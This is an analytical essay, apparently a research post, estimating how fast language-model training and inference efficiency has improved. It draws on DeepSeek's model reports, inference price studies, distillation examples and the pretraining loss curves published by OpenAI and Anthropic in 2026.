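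At that rate, he reasoned, a model as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less to train by early 2025. V3 was about two times weaker, so it would have been normal for it to cost eight times less. Eight times V3's cost is about $45 million, and Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions, so V3 was on trend at best. He repeated the estimate in a ChinaTalk interview, saying that costs fell fourfold per year, "roughly that, give or take".

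Amodei's argument is a good answer to the claim that V3 was a unique breakthrough, but it is much weaker evidence that progress had sped up, because it assumes the fourfold rate. He did say that the rate had probably "sped up significantly" since his team's 2020 paper, which gave 1.68-fold a year. But that paper, by Hernandez and Brown, studied image classifiers, and their own data for machine translation already gave 3.9-fold a year.

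The two figures also measure different things, since the 1.68-fold figure is for operations and the fourfold trend that Amodei applies to V3 is for cost. He lists new generations of hardware among the causes of that trend. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses Epoch AI's figure of 30% more operations per dollar each year from hardware. At that rate, a fourfold yearly fall in cost leaves about threefold for everything else, which is the same as Ho and colleagues' estimate for the years up to 2023.

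The rest of his evidence is a comparison of prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, beat it on almost all benchmarks and cost customers about a tenth as much, which is a 6.3-fold fall in price per year. Prices depend on profit margins and model size as well as training efficiency, so this comparison cannot establish how fast training compute was falling.

### What the fourfold figure contains

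In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (February 2026), Steven Byrnes says he thinks Amodei's fourfold annual rate is too high if it refers to better learning algorithms. Compounded over the seven years that Amodei had worked on Transformers, that rate would give a 16,000-fold gain. A commenter objected that Amodei had given a rate for the present, not for the whole period. Byrnes changed his wording but still thought Amodei must believe in at least a 3,000-fold gain. He also doubted that progress was much faster than in 2020, when there were more easy improvements left to find. The commenter replied that Amodei might point to the growing number of researchers and perhaps to help from AI systems, though the commenter was inclined to reject the second explanation.

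Byrnes says he has no experience training language models, and his figures are rough guesses. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, have probably raised efficiency less than tenfold, or about 30% a year. He has separate categories for better training data (including text from stronger models), methods that let models handle longer texts, and engineering for a particular set of chips. He thinks this engineering can bring large savings but always reaches a limit, since no chip can be busy more than 100% of the time.

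He suspects that Amodei's figure includes some of this engineering twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of peak speed, and the rate drops to 40% when it buys more because the larger cluster is harder to coordinate. If its engineers bring the rate back to 60%, they might record a 1.5-fold improvement. An outsider who multiplies that by the growth in the company's compute would overstate its progress, because each chip is doing no more than before. The same double counting can happen when engineers adapt training to a new chip that handles low-precision arithmetic faster. V3's training used 8-bit arithmetic, for example, so an analyst who calculates compute from the chips' 8-bit speed would count the gain twice by also treating it as a better method.

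Byrnes checked his account against Karpathy's nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes divides the 600-fold saving into 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from engineering and 8-fold from better data. Together these cut the cost 2.5-fold a year, or 1.9-fold without hardware and about 1.3-fold from learning algorithms alone. The split is a guess meant to test whether his account was plausible, so it cannot confirm that account.

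In an earlier version Byrnes had allowed up to 20-fold for engineering. A commenter answered that the true figure was nearer twofold and listed the share of peak speed that large training runs had achieved:

| Training run | Year | Share of peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM (one chip) | 2019 | 30% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 | 2024 | 38–43% |
| MegaScale | 2024 | 55% |
| Llama 4 | 2025 | 39% |

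The highest figure is less than twice the lowest. Byrnes accepted the point and rewrote the passage. He now argues that engineers must keep working to hold the share steady as clusters grow, and that this work does not appear as growth in efficiency. V3's 23% is lower than all of these figures, which is consistent with his argument.

The same commenter, who had used Anthropic's Claude to write much of the reply, also thought Byrnes's estimate for algorithms was too low because it relied on Gundlach and colleagues' experiments. Those had tested about six methods, while V3 and other recent models used many more. One of these is Muon, an optimizer that the commenter credited with about a twofold gain by itself. Gundlach replied that his study covered only the period up to mid-2023 and that he considered the newer methods important. Controlled experiments therefore provide little evidence about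 the methods that distinguish V3 from its predecessors, and how much those methods contribute is still a matter of judgement.

### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek's later models offer a better comparison than Meta's or Anthropic's, because one company trained them all and published the same facts about each. The first, R1, was released in January 2025 and added reinforcement learning to V3. Epoch AI estimates that the main stage of reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. R1 roughly matched OpenAI's reasoning model o1, though o1 scored higher on 6 of 11 benchmarks. Amodei explained that spending on this kind of training was still so small that going from $0.1 million to $1 million brought huge gains. Companies can only make those early gains once, so R1 is weak evidence of a lasting rise in the rate of efficiency gains.

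V3.1 and V3.2 kept V3's basic design, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes the next new design, V4, which uses the Muon optimizer for most of its parameters and attention methods that need less compute on long texts. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) followed in September. The calculation that Epoch AI used for V3 also gives the approximate pretraining compute of V4 and V4.1-Flash.

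| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP |

Before post-training, V4-Flash scored higher than V3.2 on 17 of the 24 benchmarks that DeepSeek reports, although it took less compute than V3. V4.1-Flash, also before post-training, was comparable to V4-Pro and 5% to 10% better on tests that DeepSeek had held back. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash has a quarter of V4-Pro's active parameters, but its 16 billion is closer to a third of V4-Pro's 49 billion. It took about 2.2 times less compute to train than V4-Pro.

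V4-Pro and V4-Flash share nearly the same training recipe, so comparing them shows roughly how much extra compute raises scores. V4-Pro used 3.9 times as much compute and scored 73.5 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, compared with 68.3 for V4-Flash. Extending the line through these two results down to V3.2's score of 65.5 suggests that the V4 recipe would need about 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP to match it. Epoch AI estimates that V3.2-Exp used 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies an efficiency gain of roughly 3.2-fold. V4.1-Flash added a further 2.2-fold gain, for a total of about sevenfold.

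The sevenfold gain on MMLU-Pro over the 21 months from V3 to V4.1-Flash works out to 3.1-fold a year. The same calculation gives 4.1-fold a year on HumanEval, a programming test, and 1.4-fold on MATH. On BigCodeBench, another programming test, V3.2 beat both V4 models, so the calculation shows no gain there. Counting from V3.2-Exp's release in September 2025 would raise the MMLU-Pro figure to sevenfold a year, but that model's basic design dates from V3, so the longer period is fairer. These estimates rely on two models per line and on DeepSeek's own tests.

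A shorter window gives a much higher rate. The V4 and V4.1-Flash reports appeared about three months apart, and a 2.2-fold saving in three months would be about 25-fold a year. If the two sets of methods were actually six months apart, the rate would be fivefold a year. Over the whole period, DeepSeek's models are consistent with the old rate of threefold a year, and they don't rule out a faster one since early 2026.

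DeepSeek credits V4.1-Flash's result partly to better training data. It reports no new algorithms in post-training, where the substantive changes were all to the data and tasks. There is less independent evidence on the finished model. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests pointed to better performance for the price, but no clear lead in ability.

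## Falling inference prices and the part played by distillation

DeepSeek publishes the size of its models and the amount of text it trained them on, but most leading companies publish little beyond their prices. Prices are therefore the most plentiful evidence on efficiency since 2023. They don't measure training efficiency directly, because a price covers the cost of running a finished model plus the seller's profit. Since 2024, the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper chips, the fall is about threefold a year. That is close to the estimate for pretraining up to 2023, although the two figures measure different things.

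### The price of a whole benchmark

AI companies charge per token, but token prices can mislead for reasoning models, which may cost little per token but write so many tokens that each answer is expensive. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026; first posted November 2025) avoids this problem by calculating the cost of running an entire benchmark. The study comes from the same MIT group that ran the controlled experiments on Transformer components.

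They recovered old token prices from Internet Archive copies of Artificial Analysis's web pages, covering April 2024 to November 2025, and used the lowest price for each model. They took benchmark scores and the number of tokens each model used from Epoch AI's records, then multiplied tokens by price to get the cost of each test. The three tests were GPQA Diamond (the hardest part of GPQA), a set of practice papers for the AIME mathematics contest, and SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix real software bugs. They had 138 prices for 93 models on GPQA Diamond, but only 21 prices for 19 models on SWE-bench Verified.

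They then fitted this formula to each benchmark:

log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

The logit of a score Y is ln(Y / (1 − Y)), which gives more weight to gains near 100%, where each extra point is harder to achieve. The coefficient β2 is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price at a fixed score. The main analysis left out any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one, since a cost-conscious customer would have no reason to choose it.

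| Benchmark | All models | Open models only | Open models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3× (2.4–11.5) | 4.6× (2.2–9.6) | 3.2× (1.5–6.8) |
| AIME practice papers | 11.7× (5.3–25.9) | 4.7× (1.9–11.3) | 3.3× (1.4–7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7× (0.7–32) | too few models | too few models |

The figures are yearly price falls, with 90% intervals in brackets. The first correction, which keeps only open models, is meant to remove changes in profit margins. Anyone can host an open model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The second correction divides by the yearly improvement in chips. Gundlach and colleagues divided by 1.43, which would be right if costs fell 30% a year. But the estimate they cite is that performance per dollar rises 30% a year, which lowers costs by a factor of only 1.3. Dividing by 1.3 would leave about 3.5-fold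 for algorithms instead of threefold.

The threefold figure also depends heavily on counting only the best-value models. When the team included every open model, the hardware-adjusted price of a fixed GPQA score rose slightly, and the AIME price fell 1.9-fold a year. They argue that developers optimise many models for things other than cost, such as speed. They also point to a similar 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency with hardware held constant, but that gain took two years, from 2023 to 2025, which is only about 1.8-fold a year.

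### The much faster falls in Epoch AI's 2025 study

In March 2025, Epoch AI published far higher figures. For each score that had at some point been the record on one of six benchmarks, it listed the successively cheaper models that matched the score and fitted a line to the logarithm of their price per token. It required at least four models per line and excluded reasoning models. The yearly price falls ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold. The fastest falls began after January 2024, and the median rose to 200-fold when Epoch AI dropped all earlier data. It attributed this rise to prices having recently started to fall faster.

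Short trends may account for some of that acceleration. Of the 21 trends in the published data, the 16 that begin before 2024 each cover between 11 months and three years, and their median price fall is about 36-fold a year. The other five begin in May or June 2024 and last less than nine months, and their median fall is nearly 700-fold a year.

One of these short lines follows the price of matching GPT-4o's score of 79 on a set of mathematics problems. OpenAI charged $7.50 per million tokens for GPT-4o in May 2024. Nine weeks later it released GPT-4o mini, which also scored 79, for $0.26. By December the cheapest option was Microsoft's Phi 4 at $0.12. Nearly all of the fall came when OpenAI added a small model alongside its large one. After that, the price fell at a rate of just under sevenfold a year, while the fitted line gives about 700-fold a year.

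Short trends can't be the whole explanation, because Epoch AI found that the rates also rose for scores that models had first reached before 2024. But restarting those trend lines in 2024 shortened them too, and the results vary widely. At GPT-4 Turbo's GPQA score, the price fell from $7.50 to $0.12 in the last seven months of the data, with most of the proportional drop coming in the final step from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, at $2.19, to Phi 4. At GPT-3's MMLU score, the fall slowed from about 12-fold a year over the whole period to roughly fourfold between April and October 2024.

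Prices for hard tasks did fall very quickly in 2024, but the later data don't suggest that they kept falling at that rate. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of a 5-fold to 10-fold fall a year comes from the 19 months after April 2024, when an acceleration should have been most visible. They attribute part of the difference from Epoch AI's results to their data omitting the technology's earliest days, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. This can't be right if Epoch AI's figures are correct, because those show slower falls in the early period. A better explanation is that Gundlach and colleagues had almost ten times as many models per benchmark, so no single release could determine a slope. They also counted the tokens that models used, which mattered less among the models Epoch AI studied. In Epoch AI's six comparisons of whole-benchmark costs with token prices, the largest gap was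 200-fold against 400-fold a year.

The two studies do agree that prices fall faster for stronger performance. In the MIT data, the price of reaching the highest band of GPQA scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell 1.7-fold. Since models reach the highest scores last, a study that adds new record scores as they appear will tend to find faster price declines in recent data, even if nothing else has changed.

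### Estimates from 2026

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates that the cost of a fixed capability falls very roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. It also says that the 2025 study is not ideal evidence, because the study left out reasoning models and was probably unusually vulnerable to models trained to do well on benchmarks. In the Epoch AI paper's example, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025 to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million to reach the same score. Each token was more expensive, so the total cost fell only about threefold, a rate of about fivefold a year. An index of token prices would have shown an almost threefold rise.

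Token prices have fallen much more slowly when capability isn't held fixed. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, estimates that prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier models, equivalent to annual falls of 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold. These figures understate the gain because the models in each tier also improved over time.

The newer estimates therefore give no sign that prices have been falling faster since 2024. They don't show that the rate stayed the same either, because no one has applied the same method to equally good data from both periods.

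### One price cut in parts

Suppose the price of reaching a given score falls from $12 to $1 per million tokens (invented figures), while the number of tokens per answer stays the same. Many different changes can contribute to a single price cut like this.

| Change | Factor | Cost of serving a million tokens | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | $4.00 | $12.00 |
| The seller cuts its markup from three times cost to twice cost | 1.5× | $4.00 | $8.00 |
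| New chips do more work per dollar | 1.33× | $3.00 | $6.00 |
| Better serving software makes more use of each chip | 1.5× | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| A model a quarter of the size reaches the same score | 4× | $0.50 | $1.00 |

Multiplying the factors gives the full 12-fold fall. Restricting the data to open models and adjusting for hardware would, at best, remove the first two factors, leaving a sixfold gain attributed to algorithms. That gain would still include improvements in serving software, which are unrelated to training efficiency. One serving technique is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a large one checks them all at once. Others compress the data that a model stores about the text it has already read.

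Outsiders cannot easily establish how large the markup is. In November 2024 the venture capital firm a16z argued that open models had reduced profit margins, because many companies could host the same model and compete on price. Epoch AI thought lower margins might explain some of the price falls but found no clear evidence of this. In the MIT data, competition seems to matter a little for GPQA, where the fall for all models was 1.15 times the fall for open ones, and a lot for AIME, where it was 2.5 times. The open-model correction removes only the difference between the two groups, so if hosts of open models also cut their margins during those 19 months, some of that cut remains in the threefold figure.

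The last row of the table is the most relevant to algorithmic efficiency. A developer who gets the same score with a quarter of the parameters and the same number of training tokens has used a quarter of the training compute, which is a fourfold gain in algorithmic efficiency. But if the smaller model needed four times as many training tokens, it took as much training compute as before, and algorithmic efficiency did not improve, even though customers pay a quarter as much.

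### Paying for cheaper inference with training compute

Because the cost of running a model depends on its size, and not on how much data it saw in training, a developer can train a small model for longer and recover the expense each time someone uses it. DeepMind's Chinchilla formula for pretraining loss gives an idea of the terms of this trade. With DeepMind's published constants, the cheapest way to reach a loss of about 1.94 is to train roughly 30 billion parameters on 2.7 trillion tokens. Smaller models can reach the same loss with more data:

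| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Compute per token when in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 2.7 trillion | 1× | 1× |
| 15 billion | 6.6 trillion | 1.2× | 0.5× |
| 7.5 billion | 32 trillion | 2.9× | 0.25× |
| 3.75 billion | 2,200 trillion | about 100× | 0.125× |

Halving the model's size takes only about 20% more training compute. Quartering it almost triples the training compute, and cutting it to an eighth would require about fifty times as much text as DeepSeek used for V4.1-Flash. By the formula, no amount of data is enough below about 2.9 billion parameters. Other researchers' fits would change the exact numbers, but the form of the equation implies a floor of this kind.

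In the third row, the cost of running the model has fallen to a quarter while algorithmic efficiency in training has fallen by a factor of almost three, so someone who looked only at prices would conclude that progress was rapid.

Developers have made this trade on a large scale. DeepSeek V3 had ten times as many training tokens per active parameter as Llama 3.1 405B, and V4.1-Flash had about 2,800 per active parameter, seven times as many as V3. In its 2024 list of reasons for falling prices, a16z also credited small models' improvement largely to training on far more tokens than the Chinchilla rule recommends. If companies chose lower running costs over training efficiency more often after 2023, prices would have fallen faster even with no change in the rate of algorithmic progress. The floor on model size limits how long such a gain can last.

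Reasoning models make the opposite trade, using more compute for each answer to save compute in training. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on scaling up post-training for a smaller model.

Bills can rise even as prices fall. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark's top-scoring model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year. Higher spending per answer also explains a good part of the progress on GPQA, where the best-value models' scores rose by 1.30 logit units a year, but only by 0.68 with the cost of the test held fixed. A score of 50% would rise to 79% in a year at the first rate and to 66% at the second. Cost made much less difference on the other two benchmarks.

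A price series also provides little information about what the newest models can do that older ones couldn't do at any price. METR (2026) notes that the cost of reaching a fixed score can be measured only for models that can reach it. It cites research in which the gains from one generation to the next came mainly from tackling more tasks and succeeding more reliably, and less from efficiency. Prices are therefore evidence about catch-up progress and leave out much of the progress at the frontier.

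The compute needed to run models still matters for AI-assisted research, because a company with a fixed stock of chips can run more automated researchers if each needs less. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models this feedback loop and cites a rate of 3.22-fold a year for inference efficiency. Progress can accelerate without extra compute only if, among other conditions, the return on efficiency research exceeds 1. Tadepalli estimates the return at 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty over whether an acceleration would happen. Tadepalli also notes that distillation and extra-long training use more training compute to reduce the compute needed for inference. The model assumes that the stock of compute no longer grows, so with an estimate this close to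 1, even a small contribution from extra training compute could determine whether the return exceeds 1.

### How distillation works

Distillation usually goes like this:

1. A developer trains a large, capable model, the teacher.
2. The teacher answers a great many questions, often writing out its reasoning. The developer throws away bad answers, for example by checking the results of mathematics problems.
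3. The developer takes a smaller pretrained model, the student, and trains it to predict the teacher's answers token by token.
4. The student may then go through reinforcement learning of its own.

In an older version of the method, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next token, which hold more information than the one token the teacher chose. This requires access to those probabilities, while training on the teacher's answers requires only the text.

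DeepSeek described an example of distillation in its January 2025 paper on R1. It used about 800,000 training samples, mostly written by R1, to train six smaller open models of 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters, made by Alibaba and Meta. For comparison, it also trained Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model using reinforcement learning with no teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
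| R1, the teacher (37 billion active parameters) | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Qwen 32B, trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B, trained on R1's answers | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 32B, reinforcement learning without a teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The 14-billion-parameter student needs about 2.6 times fewer operations per token than R1 and scored only ten points lower on the AIME. It also did much better than the 32-billion-parameter model trained without a teacher. This is probably because a weak model seldom earns a reward early in reinforcement learning, while the teacher's answers provide successful solutions from the start.

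### Counting the teacher's compute

Most estimates leave out the teacher's compute, which makes a large difference in this case. Pretraining the 14-billion-parameter model took about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP, assuming that Alibaba used the roughly 18 trillion tokens it reported for this family. If the 800,000 examples averaged 10,000 tokens each, generating them with R1 took about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, and training the student on them for one pass took about 7 × 10^20. Both are under a thousandth of the pretraining figure, so distillation appears to add almost no compute.

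Training R1, the teacher, took about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, including the pretraining of V3. If the teacher's compute is left out, the student needed 2.6 times less compute than R1 and had somewhat weaker results. If it is included, the student's total is 5.4 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.4 times as much as R1. Dividing R1's compute equally among its six students brings this student's total to about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP. An equal split is also arbitrary, since DeepSeek built R1 to be a product and not just a teacher.

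Whether to count the teacher's training depends on the question. An estimate of how cheaply a developer can now match last year's models should leave it out, because the teacher already exists and its answers are easy to get. But if the aim is to measure how much training methods have improved, it should be included, because the student could not have reached its score without the teacher.

Prices have the same problem, though it is harder to see. A company that builds a student from someone else's open model doesn't pay to train the teacher, so its price includes none of that cost. This could affect the threefold estimate in particular, because that estimate comes from open models. Chinese companies make many of the best open models, and some have far less compute than the leading American companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times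 as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Companies with little compute have the most to gain from distillation. Restricting the data to open models removes the effect of profit margins but may increase the effect of other companies' training compute.

### A steady gain or a single jump

Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as part of their threefold yearly gain, along with better data and mixtures of experts, but don't measure how much each contributes. Some observers think distillation accounts for most of the gain. As the largest models improve, so do the smaller models distilled from them, which can soon match scores that used to require a large model.

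The objection is that distillation should help only once. When developers first adopt it, the performance gap between small and large models shrinks. After that, both improve at the same pace, so distillation adds nothing further unless the method improves.

Both descriptions can be true at the same time. Suppose that a company sells a model in three sizes each year, that the two smaller ones learn from the largest, and that the gaps between them never change:

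| | Large model, $10 per test | Small model, $1 per test | Smallest model, $0.10 per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| Year 2 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Year 3 | 80 | 70 | 60 |

In this example, the distillation method doesn't improve, and a student is always ten points behind the next model up. Yet the price of a score of 60 falls tenfold a year, from $10 to $1 to $0.10. It keeps falling as long as the largest model keeps improving, for whatever reason. If the company puts more compute into that model every year but uses no new methods, a price study that adjusts for hardware and margins will still attribute the whole tenfold gain to algorithms.

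The size of this effect depends on why large models improve. The central estimates in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* imply that training compute, growing fivefold a year, adds about 0.27 units of capability a year, and better methods add about 0.30. If the entire threefold fall in prices came from student models improving along with their teachers, larger training runs would account for nearly half of it on a logarithmic scale, and better methods would account for a fall of about 1.8-fold a year. These numbers are uncertain, and the case is extreme because serving software and longer training clearly contributed as well.

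Evidence is mixed on whether student models can outperform their teachers. Phi 4, the cheapest model at the end of nine of Epoch AI's 21 price lines, was trained on large amounts of text written by other models. Microsoft reported that Phi 4 beat its teacher, GPT-4o, on GPQA and on mathematics problems, and argued that its methods for producing training data went beyond distillation. If so, part of the fall in prices in late 2024 came from better methods. DeepSeek's students did not beat their teacher, R1, and DeepSeek concluded that further gains in capability would probably still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

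Epoch AI also considers heavily distilled models more brittle in use than their benchmark scores suggest. It expects models below some size to lack strong general abilities, however they are trained. The price of reaching the lowest GPQA scores fell only 1.7-fold a year, which is consistent with such a limit because the cheapest models at that level were already small and could not shrink much further. After adjusting for cheaper chips, the gain is only about 1.2-fold to 1.3-fold a year.

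Training students of the same size with the same teacher, but with methods from different years, could separate these effects, because any improvement would come from the methods. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, and the price data can't replace it while training compute at the frontier keeps growing.

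## Pretraining loss curves published by OpenAI and Anthropic

Pretraining loss excludes post-training, serving software and the seller's margin, all of which affect a model's price along with the cost of training. Ho and colleagues used this measure for models up to 2023. The leading companies kept their figures private until OpenAI published a curve on 22 November 2026 and Anthropic followed on 4 December. OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did before, while Anthropic's speed-up is less clear. Neither company gave the training compute for each point, so the curves combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs.

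### OpenAI's 13 base models

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the log-perplexity of 13 base models, which have been pretrained but not post-trained. He describes pretraining as training a compressor. Predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, because a program that can predict most of a file has to store only what it would get wrong. OpenAI tested every model on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

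GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of e^(−0.99), or 37%. The two oldest values in the table are approximate and come from Aubard's *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (2026). The others come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of both companies' data.

| Model | Date | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
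|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 41% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had only slightly lower loss than GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier. He concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in between came from post-training and reasoning, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3. He reads GPT-5.5's loss as about the same as GPT-4.5's, so the first part of the 2026 decline only brought OpenAI back to a level it had reached a year earlier.

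### Two slopes and a break

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data, joined at a break in February 2026. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. The chart shows OpenAI's unreleased model, which was left out of the fit. Its loss is 0.029 below that of GPT-6.2 Astra, which dates from the same month, so including it would probably have made the second line steeper.

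The sevenfold figure is imprecise. METR gives a range of about four to ten, depending on how one fits the trend, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The ratio is sensitive to the early slope because that slope is small. If it were 0.012 or 0.032 instead of 0.022, the speed-up would be 13-fold or 5-fold.

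It is also reasonable to follow only the models that set a new record. From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, the record fell by 0.018 a year. From GPT-4.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, it fell by 0.066 a year, 3.7 times as fast. By this method, the faster period starts with GPT-4.5, a year before METR's break, so the steep part of the curve is spread over 21 months instead of nine. The speedup is still visible, and OpenAI itself describes a steep acceleration in 2026, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026).

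### From a fall in loss to a multiple of compute

A loss is not an efficiency, but a scaling law can translate one into the other. The form that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to their small Transformers will do:

L = E + A × C^(−a)

Here L is the loss, C the training compute and E the floor, the error that no model can remove. Suppose that OpenAI had kept its old recipe and simply trained with more compute until the loss fell from L1 to L2. Rearranging the formula gives the factor by which compute would have had to grow:

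C2 / C1 = ((L1 − E) / (L2 − E))^(1/a)

The constant A cancels, leaving the floor and the exponent. Extrapolating METR's steeper line back from GPT-6.2 Astra gives a loss of about 0.88 when the trend changed. The loss fell from 0.902 to 0.880 in the year before that, and it would fall to 0.724 after a full year at the new rate.

This estimate uses an exponent of 0.093, which Gundlach and colleagues found for the modern Transformer, and a guessed floor of 0.3. Before the break, the part of the loss above the floor shrank from 0.602 to 0.580, a ratio of 1.038. Raising that ratio to the power 1/0.093 gives 1.5, so the old recipe would have needed 1.5 times as much compute to match the year's progress. After the break, the part above the floor shrank from 0.580 to 0.424, a ratio of 1.37, so the old recipe would have needed 29 times as much.

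The second exponent in the next table, 0.15, is roughly what DeepMind's Chinchilla formula implies for a developer who divides compute well between model size and data.

| Floor E | Slow year, a = 0.093 | Fast year, a = 0.093 | Slow year, a = 0.15 | Fast year, a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3× | 8× | 1.2× | 3.7× |
| 0.3 | 1.5× | 29× | 1.3× | 8× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 290× | 1.5× | 34× |
| 0.6 | 2.3× | 6,400× | 1.7× | 230× |

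The same fall in loss can therefore mean a 4-fold or a 6,400-fold increase in effective compute. The estimate depends most on the floor, the lowest loss possible on this text. A drop of 0.156 is small if the loss can go to zero and very large if only 0.28 remains above the floor. Aubard reports Pachocki as saying that nobody knows the floor. It must be below 0.732, because the unreleased model has reached that loss.

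METR's range adds more uncertainty. If the exponent is 0.093, the floor is 0.3 and the earlier slope is unchanged, a fourfold speed-up would imply a 6-fold gain in the fast year, and a tenfold speed-up would imply a 170-fold gain. The fast year is also partly a projection, because only about nine months have passed since the break. So far the loss has fallen from 0.88 to about 0.76, which is equivalent to using 12 times as much compute.

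If the exponent is the same in both years, it does not affect the ratio of their growth rates, measured in powers of ten. By this measure, effective compute grew about 8 times as fast in the fast year as in the slow one with a floor of 0, and about 11 times as fast with a floor of 0.6. Uncertainty about the exponent and the floor therefore does little to weaken the evidence for a speed-up, although it leaves the factor by which effective compute grew each year almost unknown.

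Both exponents come from other texts and from models far smaller than OpenAI's, but GPT-4.5 provides a rough check. With a floor of 0.3, they imply that its advantage over GPT-4o corresponds to only 1.4 to 1.7 times as much compute. If OpenAI used several times as much compute for GPT-4.5 as for GPT-4o, its loss falls more slowly with compute than the table assumes, and the drop in 2026 corresponds to an even larger increase in effective compute.

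### Larger runs or better methods

Effective compute is training compute times the efficiency multiplier, and both factors are unknown for the figures in the table. The figures equal efficiency gains only if the developer kept its training compute constant. Dividing them by several plausible rates of compute growth, with the floor at 0.3, shows how much the implied efficiency gains depend on the rate assumed.

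| Growth in training compute in the fast year | Efficiency gain if a = 0.093 | Efficiency gain if a = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29× | 8× |
| 3× | 9.7× | 2.7× |
| 5× | 5.8× | 1.6× |
| 10× | 2.9× | 0.8× |

If training compute grew fivefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates for leading language models, the efficiency gain could be well above or well below the old threefold rate. The bottom right cell would mean that methods got worse, which is hard to believe, so either compute grew less than tenfold or the constants are wrong. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same curve plotted against training FLOP, which would settle more than any refinement of the fit.

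The flat years are just as ambiguous, because a company can use better methods to make models cheaper instead of stronger. If OpenAI's methods improved threefold a year and it halved the compute of each new base model, effective compute would grow only 1.5-fold a year. GPT-5, which took less training compute than GPT-4.5, fits this pattern. If a company then returned to larger training runs, its loss curve would bend sharply with no change in the pace of research. At the same threefold rate of improvement, a 29-fold gain in effective compute in one year would require about ten times as much training compute, while an 8-fold gain would require less than three times as much.

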